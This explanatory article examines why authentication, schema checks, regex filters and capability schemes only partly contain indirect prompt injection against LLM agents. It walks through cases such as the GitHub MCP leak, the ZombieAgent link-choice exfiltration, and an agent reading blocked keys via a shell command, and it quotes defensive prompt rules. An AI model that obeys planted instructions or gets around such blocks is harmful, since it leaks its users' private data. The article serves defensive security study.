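# Why access controls and network policy fail to contain prompt injection in language-model systems

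## Instructions hidden in text that a language model reads

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. The attacker puts an instruction into something the model will read, and the model acts on it as though the software's developer or user had given it. In a chatbot that can only reply with text, the result is a bad answer. But developers now connect models to mailboxes, databases, browsers and payment systems. A model connected to such tools that chooses or carries out actions for a user is an *agent*. An agent that obeys an injected instruction can send a message or move money, using permissions that its owner granted on purpose. For this reason, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, class injection in agents as a problem of authorisation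 rather than content.

### How text becomes an action

The application assembles the model's input from several parts. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, and they state what the application is for, which tools exist and what the model must not do. The user's request follows. If the task needs an email, a web page or a document, the application fetches it and adds the text. All of this forms a single sequence, the *context window*. Developers put markers between the parts, and model makers train their models to give some parts more weight than others, but the markers are part of the same sequence.

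The model's output is also text, which it produces by computing a likely next token (a word or a fragment of one), appending it and repeating. Because the developer has described each tool and the format for requesting it, some of that output is a *tool call*, a structured request that names a program and supplies its arguments, such as an email's recipient, subject and body. Ordinary code runs the program under the application's own credentials and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. A long task may repeat this loop many times, and anything already in the window can influence the next call.

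A model can wrongly act on a request in the text it reads even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client and instructed the model, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. One message was a friendly note about a team event, in which the sender asked a human colleague to send back a confirmation. The model produced a call to the email-sending tool.

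### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), published on 12 September 2022, which described examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that task and print a phrase Goodside had chosen, and the model printed it. In *direct* injection such as this, the user supplies the hostile instruction. In the early cases, users were mostly attacking their own sessions.

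In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described *indirect* prompt injection (from here on, "injection") in *Not what you've signed up for*. This variant matters more for agents. The attacker, who never talks to the application, places an instruction in *untrusted content*, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written, and waits for the application to fetch it. He might publish a web page that a search will turn up, plant text in a code repository, or email someone whose assistant reads the mail. The victim is the user, who has typed nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues showed the attack working on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page that a human visitor could not see was enough to change the model's behaviour.

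### Why SQL injection had a cure

Security engineers had already met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web page lets visitors search for a supplier by name, and the program behind it builds the query by joining its own fixed text to whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add their own commands. The database parses the result as a single string, with nothing to mark which parts came from the program and which from the visitor.

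A *parameterised query* removes the ambiguity by changing the order of events. The program first sends the query with an empty slot for the name. The database parses the query and settles its structure, including which table to search and on what condition. The visitor's text then goes into the slot as a value. Any commands in it cannot run because the parsing is over, so the program does not need to recognise an attack. Narisetty and colleagues find the same pattern, which they summarise as "detection lost and structure won", in other members of the family. One is the buffer overflow, where an attacker's data spills into memory that the processor treats as program code. Marking data as non-executable closed off much of that problem.

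Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database executes instructions and stores or compares data, and it handles the two separately. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so a developer cannot fix the structure in advance or reserve a slot whose contents will be treated only as data. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions over data, or mark which part of the text is data, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is,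 and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" whose designers should plan for it to be confused.

Models do learn to distinguish instructions from data to some extent, even if nobody built the distinction in. But a parameterised query is guaranteed to keep the two separate for every possible input, whereas a trained model does so only at some rate, which has to be measured.

Zverev and colleagues devised a way to do that. They take a task, some data for the task, and an unrelated question, the *probe*, whose answer is a single word unlikely to turn up otherwise. In one case the task is to judge whether a piece of business news is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the probe. The researchers run each case twice, once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should answer it,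 and once in the data, where it should not. The separation score is then

*cases where the model answers the probe in the instructions but not in the data ÷ all cases where it answers the probe in the instructions.*

A perfect model would score 100%, and one that ignored the boundary would score close to zero. Over 9,160 cases, nine models available in 2024 scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B), so even the best answered more than a quarter of the questions it should have ignored. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. The researchers suspect that weaker models score higher on this test because they struggle to do two things at once, and they doubt that scale alone will fix the problem.

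Labelling the two parts and telling GPT-4 to take instructions from only one of them raised its score to 95.3%. However, GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test cases, and hundreds of failures remained. On the seven open models, the same approach raised the average only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, raised that average to 95.5%, but the share of probes the models answered when they *should* have answered fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

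These are old models, and newer ones may well do better. The probes were also harmless trivia, and nobody was trying to defeat the labels. Narisetty and colleagues read the results as showing that separation "cannot be enforced inside the model", but the experiment does not establish that. Zverev and colleagues themselves say that tests of this kind never prove impossibility. They suggest that a real solution may need a different architecture, and *ASIDE* (2025), an attempt to build one, uses their score as its main measure. The results do support the NCSC's more cautious position. Separation in the models tested was a tendency, not a guarantee, and an attacker who can keep sending emails can succeed even if it rarely fails.

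### An accounts assistant

A company might give its accounts department an assistant of this kind, which reads the department's shared inbox, looks up supplier records, sends email and fetches web pages. A supplier's invoice could then arrive containing, among the payment terms, a request to send the company's supplier list to an outside address.

A clerk asks the assistant to summarise the day's invoices. The assistant calls the inbox tool, which adds the text of the invoice to the context window alongside the developer's instructions and the clerk's request. If the model treats the instruction hidden in the invoice as part of its job, it looks up the supplier records and emails them to an address the attacker can read. Security engineers call this removal of data *exfiltration*. The attacker has no account at the company, so the attack relies on the assistant's access. This makes the assistant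 a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Greshake and colleagues sketched a very similar case in 2023, with a personal assistant that can read mail, reach private data and send messages.

Between the invoice and the outgoing email the company would normally have four kinds of check.

| Check | What it inspects | In the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
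| Authentication and authorisation | Credentials, and the permissions attached to them | Whether the assistant's account may read supplier records and send mail |
| Schema validation | The form of a tool call: required fields, data types, permitted values | Whether the email request has a valid address, a subject and a body |
| Rate limits | The number of calls, or the volume of data, in a given period | How many emails the assistant has sent this hour |
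| Network segmentation and outbound allowlists | The source and destination of a connection | Whether the assistant's server may connect to the mail server or to a particular website |

Nothing in the middle column refers to who wrote the sentence that led to the call.

### How often injections turn up on the public web

Planted instructions do exist on the open web, but they are rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 known phrasings, then excluded tutorials and news articles that merely quote them. In 1.2 billion URLs they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. This count is a minimum, since the search would miss disguised wording and most languages other than English.

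Few of these injections were written to steal information. Site operators had placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, and many of the texts were written to forbid AI systems from reusing the content, expose bots, or make scrapers produce useless output. Injections found through two internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387, of which 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

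Google's analysts ran a similar search on successive editions of the same archive and found a relative increase of 32% in the injections they class as malicious between November 2025 and February 2026. Their security blog post doesn't give the counts behind this percentage, so the rise could be from a very small base. Most of the injections they describe are pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI crawlers out. They found a few generally crude attempts to steal data or wipe the reader's machine, and no significant use of the exfiltration techniques that researchers had published in 2025. They still expect attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work.

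In April 2026 Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, described ten injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on live sites (a *payload* is the text of the planted instruction). Several appear malicious, including one to make a $5,000 PayPal transfer, one to delete files and one to reveal a secret access key. Others look more like jokes aimed at AI summarisers, such as a request for a poem about corn. Sewani takes the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. That may be right, but people copying a phrase from one another would produce the same repetition. Khodayari and colleagues found 54 templates behind 95% of their whole collection, most of which was the work of site owners.

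Sewani also writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but his evidence is only the pages themselves. He documents no agent that read one and followed its instructions. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, has the same gap. Like Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks. The report's most striking find is a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 grades such cases by the attacker's intent and says it knows of no confirmed instance in which the trick worked on an ad-checking system in use.

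Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow these planted instructions by asking 13 models to summarize a hundred of the pages in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, about 1.6%. The rate rose to 3.9% when the page was reduced to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden, and to 8% for the smallest models in that format. It fell to 0.2% with the raw server response, although about a quarter of those runs failed, largely because the page was too long for the model. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and still followed it.

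These models had no tools to misuse, and nearly all the texts only told them to drop their task, so the 1.6% figure is weak evidence about an attacker who refines his wording against one particular agent. The archive searches also don't cover private mailboxes, where the accounts assistant would receive its invoice.

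## Authentication and authorisation

When the company installed the accounts assistant, it gave the assistant an account. The application holds a credential for that account, usually a *token*, which is a secret string of characters. When the assistant requests the supplier records, the application's code attaches the token to the model's tool call. The database checks that the token is genuine and current, and finds the account it belongs to (authentication). It then checks whether that account may read the supplier table (authorisation). Both checks pass, and the database returns the records. The mail server goes through the same steps for the outgoing email.

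These answers are all correct. The token is real, the request came from the assistant, and the company allowed the assistant to read supplier records. But the checks only establish who is calling. The database receives an account, an operation and a table name, but not the sentence in the context window that led to the call. A request prompted by the clerk can therefore be identical to one prompted by the invoice.

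The checks still prevent a lot. Without them, the supplier could query the database directly, without an injection. They also set a limit on the damage, because an injected instruction cannot reach the payroll if the assistant's account has no access to it. David C advises designers to treat that limit as the worst case and to assume that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

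### Hardy's compiler

This problem long predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into executable code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system opened it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

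The compiler used its own permission to access that file on behalf of a customer who had none. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler "serves two masters": it has some authority from the customer who runs it and some from Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Security engineers call permissions *ambient authority* when they apply to everything a program does, regardless of what prompted it.

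Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could block debugging output to its own directory, but some people had good reason to put output there. It could keep a list of sensitive files, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to specify which of its two authorities it was using, and this would have stopped the attack on the billing file. But some other programs needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protecting.

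*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the pattern to four conditions: someone lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the person without it sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The supplier and the accounts assistant meet all four, with the invoice as the request. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's two masters to coding agents, where the masters are the person who installed the agent and whatever outside file or tool description the agent last retrieved. The parallel is imperfect because Tymshare's customer had some authority of his own, while a retrieved file has none.

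### Whether capabilities cure a model

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the chosen file instead of typing its name. The customer could not do the same with the billing file because they would never have had a capability for it.

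David C argues that capabilities do not solve this problem for language models, which he regards as inherently confusable. He is right in some cases, but capabilities do protect the supplier list when the clerk asks the accounts assistant only for a summary of the day's invoices. That request comes with a capability to read the inbox and nothing else. Even if an invoice persuades the model to look for the supplier list, the assistant has no capability to read it, and naming the list in an invoice does not create one.

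Now suppose the clerk asks the assistant to compare each invoice with the supplier's record and email the supplier about any discrepancy. The assistant needs permission to read the records and send email. Hardy's compiler would also have held two capabilities, but its programmers would have decided in advance which one to use for each output. In the agent, the model makes that choice during the task, after reading the invoice. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a single call, where capabilities deal with the confused deputy, and a program working through many steps, which may hold several unrelated authorities at the same time.

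*DelegateGuard* (2026) examines what capabilities can prevent when each holder may pass on a weaker one but never a stronger one. Against an attacker who works within the permissions already granted, such capabilities stop an agent from sending data to an outside destination that the grant does not cover, widening its own permissions or reusing a permission after its owner has revoked it. The paper also proves that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Such a monitor cannot distinguish an email with a question about one invoice from an email with the whole supplier list, because both are the same permitted call.

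So David C's claim holds for the model but only partly for the system around it, which is compatible with his advice to put the safeguards outside the model. There is some newer evidence that models are becoming harder to confuse. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. None of 720 attempts, drawn from 72 injection scenarios, succeeded against three of Anthropic's recent models. The agent was running in a mode where software reviews its actions, so the test measured the model and the reviewer together. Willison wants independent confirmation, and describes an attack through a malicious software package that he doubts any version of this mode could stop.

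### The GitHub connector

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents a case on GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private *repositories*. GitHub's connector for agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to tools. The researchers set up an account with a Pac-Man game in a public repository and personal projects in several private ones. Anyone can post an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing an injection.

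The account's owner then asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, went into the private repositories and copied information from them into a *pull request*, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone can read. The pull request included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plans to move to South America.

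| Step | Question for GitHub's access control | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger posts the issue | May the public post issues here? | Yes, the repository is public |
| The agent reads the issue | May this account read the repository? | Yes |
| The agent reads the private repositories | May this account read them? | Yes, it owns them |
| The agent opens the pull request | May this account propose changes here? | Yes |

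Invariant Labs stresses that the connector's code has no flaw for GitHub to patch. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could see private data because it worked on the user's account. The application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many people switch to approving everything. The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own data, and Invariant Labs sells tools against such attacks. But the company published a full record of the agent's actions, and the argument about permissions does not depend on how often the injection works.

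A similar case followed within weeks at Supabase, which hosts databases. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a scenario from the security company General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant uses a connector whose database role bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may see. An instruction in a customer's ticket can then make the assistant copy private data to a place the customer can read. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that row-level security remained fully enforced and that the connector was running with higher privileges. Both descriptions can be true, because the database correctly applied its rules to a role that is exempt from them. Supabase says no customer has reported a leak through such a connector.

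### What attestation proves

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same threat on high-performance computing clusters, the large shared machines that research groups use for simulation and data analysis, and calls it the hijacked authorised agent. Authentication keeps out an agent with no valid account, and authorisation stops one from exceeding its permissions, but a hijacked agent already has a valid account and the permissions it needs. If a researcher on three projects gives her agent access to all three datasets, an instruction planted in one can direct the agent to the others. The cluster has to allow the agent's encrypted requests to its language model, and the data can leave inside those requests.

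Attestation traditionally means signed proof of what software a machine is running. Li and colleagues extend this to behaviour. Their system, AEGIS, gives each job a profile of what its task requires, including the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and the amount of data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does. Once a second it signs the record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and can slow, suspend or kill the job.

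AEGIS detected all four attacks that the researchers built, in each of three trials. Detection took a median of about half a second, during which 50 to 519 bytes typically leaked. That is more than enough for a password, though only a tiny part of a genomics dataset. AEGIS raised no alarms on six harmless workflows. But four attacks are too few to show much about how it would perform against a determined adversary, and in a separate test it caught one of them only with an optional layer that looks for known injection patterns. Li and colleagues say attackers can evade defences of that kind.

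If the operating system and the monitor are sound, the signed record proves that a particular job opened certain files and made certain connections. The comparison shows whether those actions fit the profile. Neither step shows whose text prompted the actions. If the accounts assistant's profile allows it to read supplier records and email outside addresses, emailing those records to an attacker complies with the profile. Li and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the profile, and that AEGIS responds to a violation after the first step has happened.

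### Narrower credentials, proxies and separate accounts

A company can also limit what the credential permits. A token valid only for the public repository would have stopped the GitHub attack, because the agent would have read the planted issue but had no private data to copy. Invariant Labs recommends restricting agents to the repositories they need, but it finds fixed token permissions too rigid for many tasks and suggests a rule that limits each session to one repository. Whatever the mechanism, the application has to set the scope, because if the model can request a wider token, instructions in the invoice can lead it to do so.

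Making the token short-lived helps less. A thief who copies a token that expires after ten minutes has little time to use it, but the accounts assistant may read the invoice and send the email within the same minute, while the token is still valid.

Narrow permissions also fail if the agent has another way to reach the same data. In November 2025 Willison described a demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity, in which a planted web page contained instructions to retrieve cloud-service keys stored in the user's project. The tool's file-reading functions blocked access to the file, but the agent read it by running a system command. Willison advises that any keys a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. Supabase offers a read-only mode and a mode confined to a single project, but regards injection as the main concern even when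 the agent can only read. It now tells developers never to connect agents directly to production data.

A proxy can keep keys away from the agent. The model writes its tool call without a key, and the proxy adds one before forwarding the call to the service. *Supabase MCP server* (Choubey, 2026) promotes a commercial gateway of this type. Because the model never receives the key, an attacker cannot extract it from the model and use it elsewhere. But the proxy will also add the key to a request that the invoice prompted the model to make.

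If the assistant has its own account instead of borrowing the clerk's, the logs show which of them did what, and the company can suspend the assistant without locking the clerk out. But a separate account can create a new confused deputy if it has more permissions than the clerk's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who is not allowed to see salaries asking an agent that is. The usual remedy is to allow only what both the user and the agent are permitted to do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends this to longer chains of delegation, so that an agent's effective authority is the intersection of the permissions of everyone in the chain.

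Limiting the assistant to the permissions it shares with the user solves the problem in the salary example but not in the invoice example. The clerk and the assistant are both allowed to read supplier records and send email, so the permissions they share are enough for the attack, and the check doesn't consider what the supplier is allowed to do.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

A rule that emerged from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X, and that David C quotes with approval, brings the supplier in. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Combined with the intersection above, this gives

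*what the assistant may do = what the clerk may do ∩ what the assistant's account may do ∩ what every author of the text it has read may do.*

In the GitHub case, the stranger who posted the issue could read public code and open a pull request, but could not read the private repositories. An agent limited to the stranger's permissions would have had nothing to leak, even if nobody recognised the injection. Similarly, limiting an agent to the supplier's permissions when it reads the invoice would stop it from querying the company's records, because suppliers cannot query them.

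Limiting an assistant to the permissions shared by everyone whose text it reads also blocks ordinary work. A clerk may reasonably ask it to compare an invoice with the supplier's record, but the rule forbids this if the supplier has no access to the record. When the assistant summarises twenty invoices, it keeps only the permissions that all twenty suppliers share. The system also has to know who wrote each text, which is difficult because attackers can forge a sender's address and a shared document may have many authors. Where authorship is uncertain, the cautious choice is to assume that a stranger wrote the text.

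Read literally, the rule also fails to protect data the assistant has already read. If the assistant looks up the supplier list before opening the invoice, the list is already in the context window. The assistant could then email the list out, because suppliers are allowed to send email and it would keep that ability too. A safe version must either withdraw tools that can send data out or track who may see each piece of data. The restriction must also last as long as the invoice's text can influence the model.

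### Signing the parts of the prompt

All of these repairs leave the context window as it is, whereas *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) tries to authenticate the text inside it. The application wraps each segment in a tag that gives its type, source and trust rating, and signs both together with a private key. A gateway checks the signatures before the prompt reaches the model and rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails. An attacker without the key cannot forge a segment marked as trusted or change a rating from untrusted to trusted.

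The signature proves that the key's holder wrapped this text with this rating and that nobody has altered either since, but it does not stop the model from obeying the text. The supplier's invoice would arrive correctly signed and rated as untrusted, with its instruction intact, and safety would still depend on the model respecting the rating. Current models are not trained on this format, so Peh began the prompt with an explanation that told them never to follow instructions in untrusted segments.

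Peh tested the scheme on restaurant reviews, which the model had to score from 1 to 5. Half the reviews contained an instruction to output 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed that instruction in 260 of 300 attempts without the scheme and in none with it. But the protected prompts added both signed tags and an explicit order to ignore such instructions, and Peh did not test the order with unsigned tags. The models never checked a signature, so the fall to zero is evidence about labelling and instructing a model, not about the value of cryptography. Labels similarly raised GPT-4's separation score in experiments by Zverev and colleagues.

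In a different test, the attacker closed the untrusted segment early and opened a fake trusted one, and the signatures let the gateway reject the prompt. Peh ran this test once, but repetition would not change the result because it follows from how signatures work. He calls the results a proof of concept and expects reliable protection only from models trained to respect the ratings. Even then, the gateway would guarantee the rating, but whether the text was acted on would still depend on the model.

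## Schema validation and content inspection

After the permission checks pass, and before the mail program runs, ordinary code checks the form of the tool call against a *schema*, a list of the fields a call must contain and what each may hold. Suppose the clerk has asked the accounts assistant to query a VAT charge, and the invoice also contains the hidden request for the supplier list. The assistant produces two calls to the email tool.

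| Field | Rule | Call the clerk wanted | Call the supplier wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One well-formed email address | The supplier's billing address | An outside address the attacker can read |
| Subject | Text, at most 100 characters | "Question about invoice 2207" | "Supplier details" |
| Body | Text, at most 500 characters | A question about the VAT charge | The names of 30 suppliers |
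| Result | | Valid | Valid |

Both calls are valid because every field is present and every value has the right form. Adding a fourth field for the name of whoever requested the email would not help, because the model would fill that in too.

Validation is still worth having. It rejects a call that has no recipient, or one that has forty recipients when the tool allows only one. Strict types also protect the programs behind the tool, because a field that accepts only whole numbers cannot be used to pass SQL commands to a database.

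The company could tighten the schema so that the recipient must be an address in its supplier records. This would block the second call as it stands, but the attacker is a supplier, so the hidden request could name his own billing address, which is in those records. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a more elaborate guard with the same weakness, ContrAgent, which flags tool calls whose targets come from untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with a fixed set of injections, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%, though the first figure comes from AgentDojo's published results rather than a fresh run. In 18% of the failures analysed in the paper, the injection led the agent to make a call in which every argument was a legitimate value, so the guard had nothing to flag. The other 82% involved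 no malicious tool call. Some of those injections, for example, only distracted the agent from its task, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

### Matching known attack strings

A company can also put a gateway in front of the model to search incoming text for phrases from known attacks. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, describe a small filter of this kind that uses regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to flag email addresses, fragments of tool-call syntax and stock phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

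A list like this catches injections built from a common template, which include most of those that Khodayari and colleagues collected. But its patterns match characters rather than meaning, so the supplier could reword his request to avoid them. He could present it as a condition of payment, write it in Welsh or spread it over two paragraphs, and the model might understand every version. No list can include every wording, and the attacker can keep trying until he finds one that is missing.

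Broader patterns catch more attacks but also more ordinary mail. Nearly every invoice contains an email address, so the first of Cheng and Tsao's rules would flag most of what the accounts department receives. In their experiments the filter recorded matches but blocked nothing, so their results don't show what blocking would have achieved. They accept that a more sophisticated attacker could evade the filter. Trained classifiers can recognise wordings that nobody has listed, but they also miss some attacks.

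The gateway also has to inspect text at every step of the task. Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) describes a since-patched flaw in Microsoft's consumer Copilot, in which safeguards covered only the initial request and the attacker's server supplied further instructions later.

Inspecting outgoing messages has a similar weakness. A filter can search each email for supplier names or bank details, but it will miss them if the model has rewritten them in a form the filter doesn't recognise or split them across several messages. The monitor in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) tags sensitive values when the agent reads them and searches for them on the way out. Because no such search can recognise every possible encoding, the monitor also keeps a running total of how much information could have left, which doesn't depend on recognising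 the data.

### How much a field can carry

Information theory measures this quantity in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a field has *n* permitted values, the receiver can learn only which of the *n* was sent. The field therefore carries at most

*log₂(n) bits per call.*

| Field | Number of permitted values | Most it can carry per call |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
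| A choice among 37 values | 37 | About 5.2 bits |
| 500 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet | 64⁵⁰⁰ | 3,000 bits |

A set of 64 symbols covers uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits and two punctuation marks. Each character can therefore carry 6 bits, and 500 characters can carry 3,000 bits, which is about the capacity of the email body in the example.

A random 16-character password drawn from the same alphabet contains 96 bits. An attacker could extract it in a single email with room to spare. He would need at least 19 calls with the 37-value field, or 96 with the yes-or-no field, however he encoded it.

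The calculation has to include everything the receiver can observe. If the receiver can tell that the validator refused a call, the refusal is one more possible message. That may be why *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the limit for a list of |D| permitted values as log₂(|D| + 1) bits per message. The timing and number of calls can also convey information, and a schema doesn't limit either.

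Capacity also adds up over a session. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a way to track this in a system for running agents at Amazon, though they have not yet implemented that part. The design keeps two running totals for each kind of private data: how much the agent has read, and how much it has sent since it began reading. The leak cannot exceed the smaller total. An agent that has read 64 bytes of payroll data and then sends two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes, even though it sent 100, because it cannot reveal more about the data than it has read.

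The same design connects two agents through a narrow field. The first agent holds private data but has no network access, and the second has network access but no private data. The second agent looks things up and offers a menu of *N* options, and the first replies with the number of its choice. That reply carries at most log₂(N) bits, or one byte for a menu of 256, however much private data the first agent has read. This limit holds only if the second agent already knows what each option means. If the first agent supplies any of the wording, all of that text counts toward the information it sends.

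These limits restrict how much information a field can carry, but not how much harm the call can do. A yes-or-no field that approves a payment carries only one bit, yet setting it to "yes" might send £50,000 to the wrong account. A small field protects the company's secrets from leaking through it, but the company still has to check what each permitted value will do.

### A choice among fixed links

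OpenAI encountered the problem of small choices with ChatGPT in 2025. ChatGPT can read a user's Gmail and open web links, and an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, had used an injection to make it append private data to a link. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open links only exactly as supplied, which replaced a free-text field with a choice from a list.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that ChatGPT's choice of which links to open could still convey data. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company, gave ChatGPT a set of fixed links, one for each of the 26 letters, the ten digits and a space. ChatGPT altered none of them, so each passed OpenAI's check. But the requests revealed to the receiving server which links ChatGPT had opened, and each choice among the 37 could carry up to 5.2 bits of the user's private data.

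Babo reported the flaw in September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, and Bugcrowd reproduced the attack. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware sells protection against such attacks, but Bugcrowd's reproduction of the attack makes Radware's central claim more credible.

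Radware doesn't say how the fix works. Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a safeguard that checks whether a link is already publicly known. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses in an index and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT may open a link automatically if the exact address is in that index. Otherwise it has to try another site or show the user a warning. An address the model has just composed from someone's private data is very unlikely to be in the index.

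The index makes it much harder to put data into a link, but the model still chooses which indexed links to open. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the safeguard a significant improvement but "not a solved problem", because if a site has enough indexed pages, each can stand for a character. It suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. That would reduce how much data can leak, but some still could. If an agent opened 37 pages once each, the order alone could convey about 143 bits, more than the password above. Any visible choice that depends on private data can leak some of it, including which branch of a plan an agent follows.

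### Where narrow types work

The fields that limit what can leave the company can also limit what an attacker can get in. If one model reads the invoice and another has the email tool, the first passes information to the second through a field, and the field's type determines how much of the supplier's text can reach the second model.

Cheng and Tsao tested a connection that still allowed free text. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the contest, 649 also worked on their own agent, which ran on the newer gpt-5-mini. They then tried three defences against those 649:

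| Defence | Successful attacks | Share of 649 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, which first turns each email into a structured record | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents: one reads the email, the other holds the email tool | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, with a structured record passed between them | 0 | 0% |

The record had fields for the sender and subject, but also free-text fields for a summary and a list of actions. With a single agent, many attacks still worked despite the structured format. Even the fall to 14.18% probably overstates the format's effect, because Cheng and Tsao selected the 649 attacks for having each succeeded once. A model's output can vary between runs, so some might have failed a second time without any defence.

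Separating the agents made a much larger difference, because the agent that read the email could not send any. In the configuration in the last row, 63.7% of the injections still reached the agent with the email tool through the first agent's summaries, and the result was zero only because that agent did not act on them. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive being summarised, and they say the defence would weaken if someone found a way to write them.

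*AgentSys* (2026) has a similar weakness. A short-lived worker reads the untrusted content and returns an object in a format the main agent specified. The main agent accepts the result if it parses as JSON, a common notation for structured data. A sentence in quotation marks is valid JSON, so this check would accept an instruction that the worker had copied into a text field.

Removing free text from the connection closes the gap. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, use one model to read untrusted content and a second, privileged model to choose actions. Many earlier designs of this kind showed the privileged model nothing from the content, so it couldn't make decisions that depended on what the content said. Jacob and colleagues let four types of data through: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values,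 and choices from a fixed list the developer wrote in advance. They also allow lists of these values, but only short ones, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

They built three agents to test the idea, each in an ordinary and a protected version:

- **Shopping.** The agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request, and an injection in a product review tries to put it off buying the right one. In the protected version, the reading model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees only the number of reviews and the median scores.
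- **Scheduling.** The agent arranges a meeting by email, and the other person tries to extract private details from the user's calendar. The reading model turns his emails into a list of time slots, each chosen from a fixed set.
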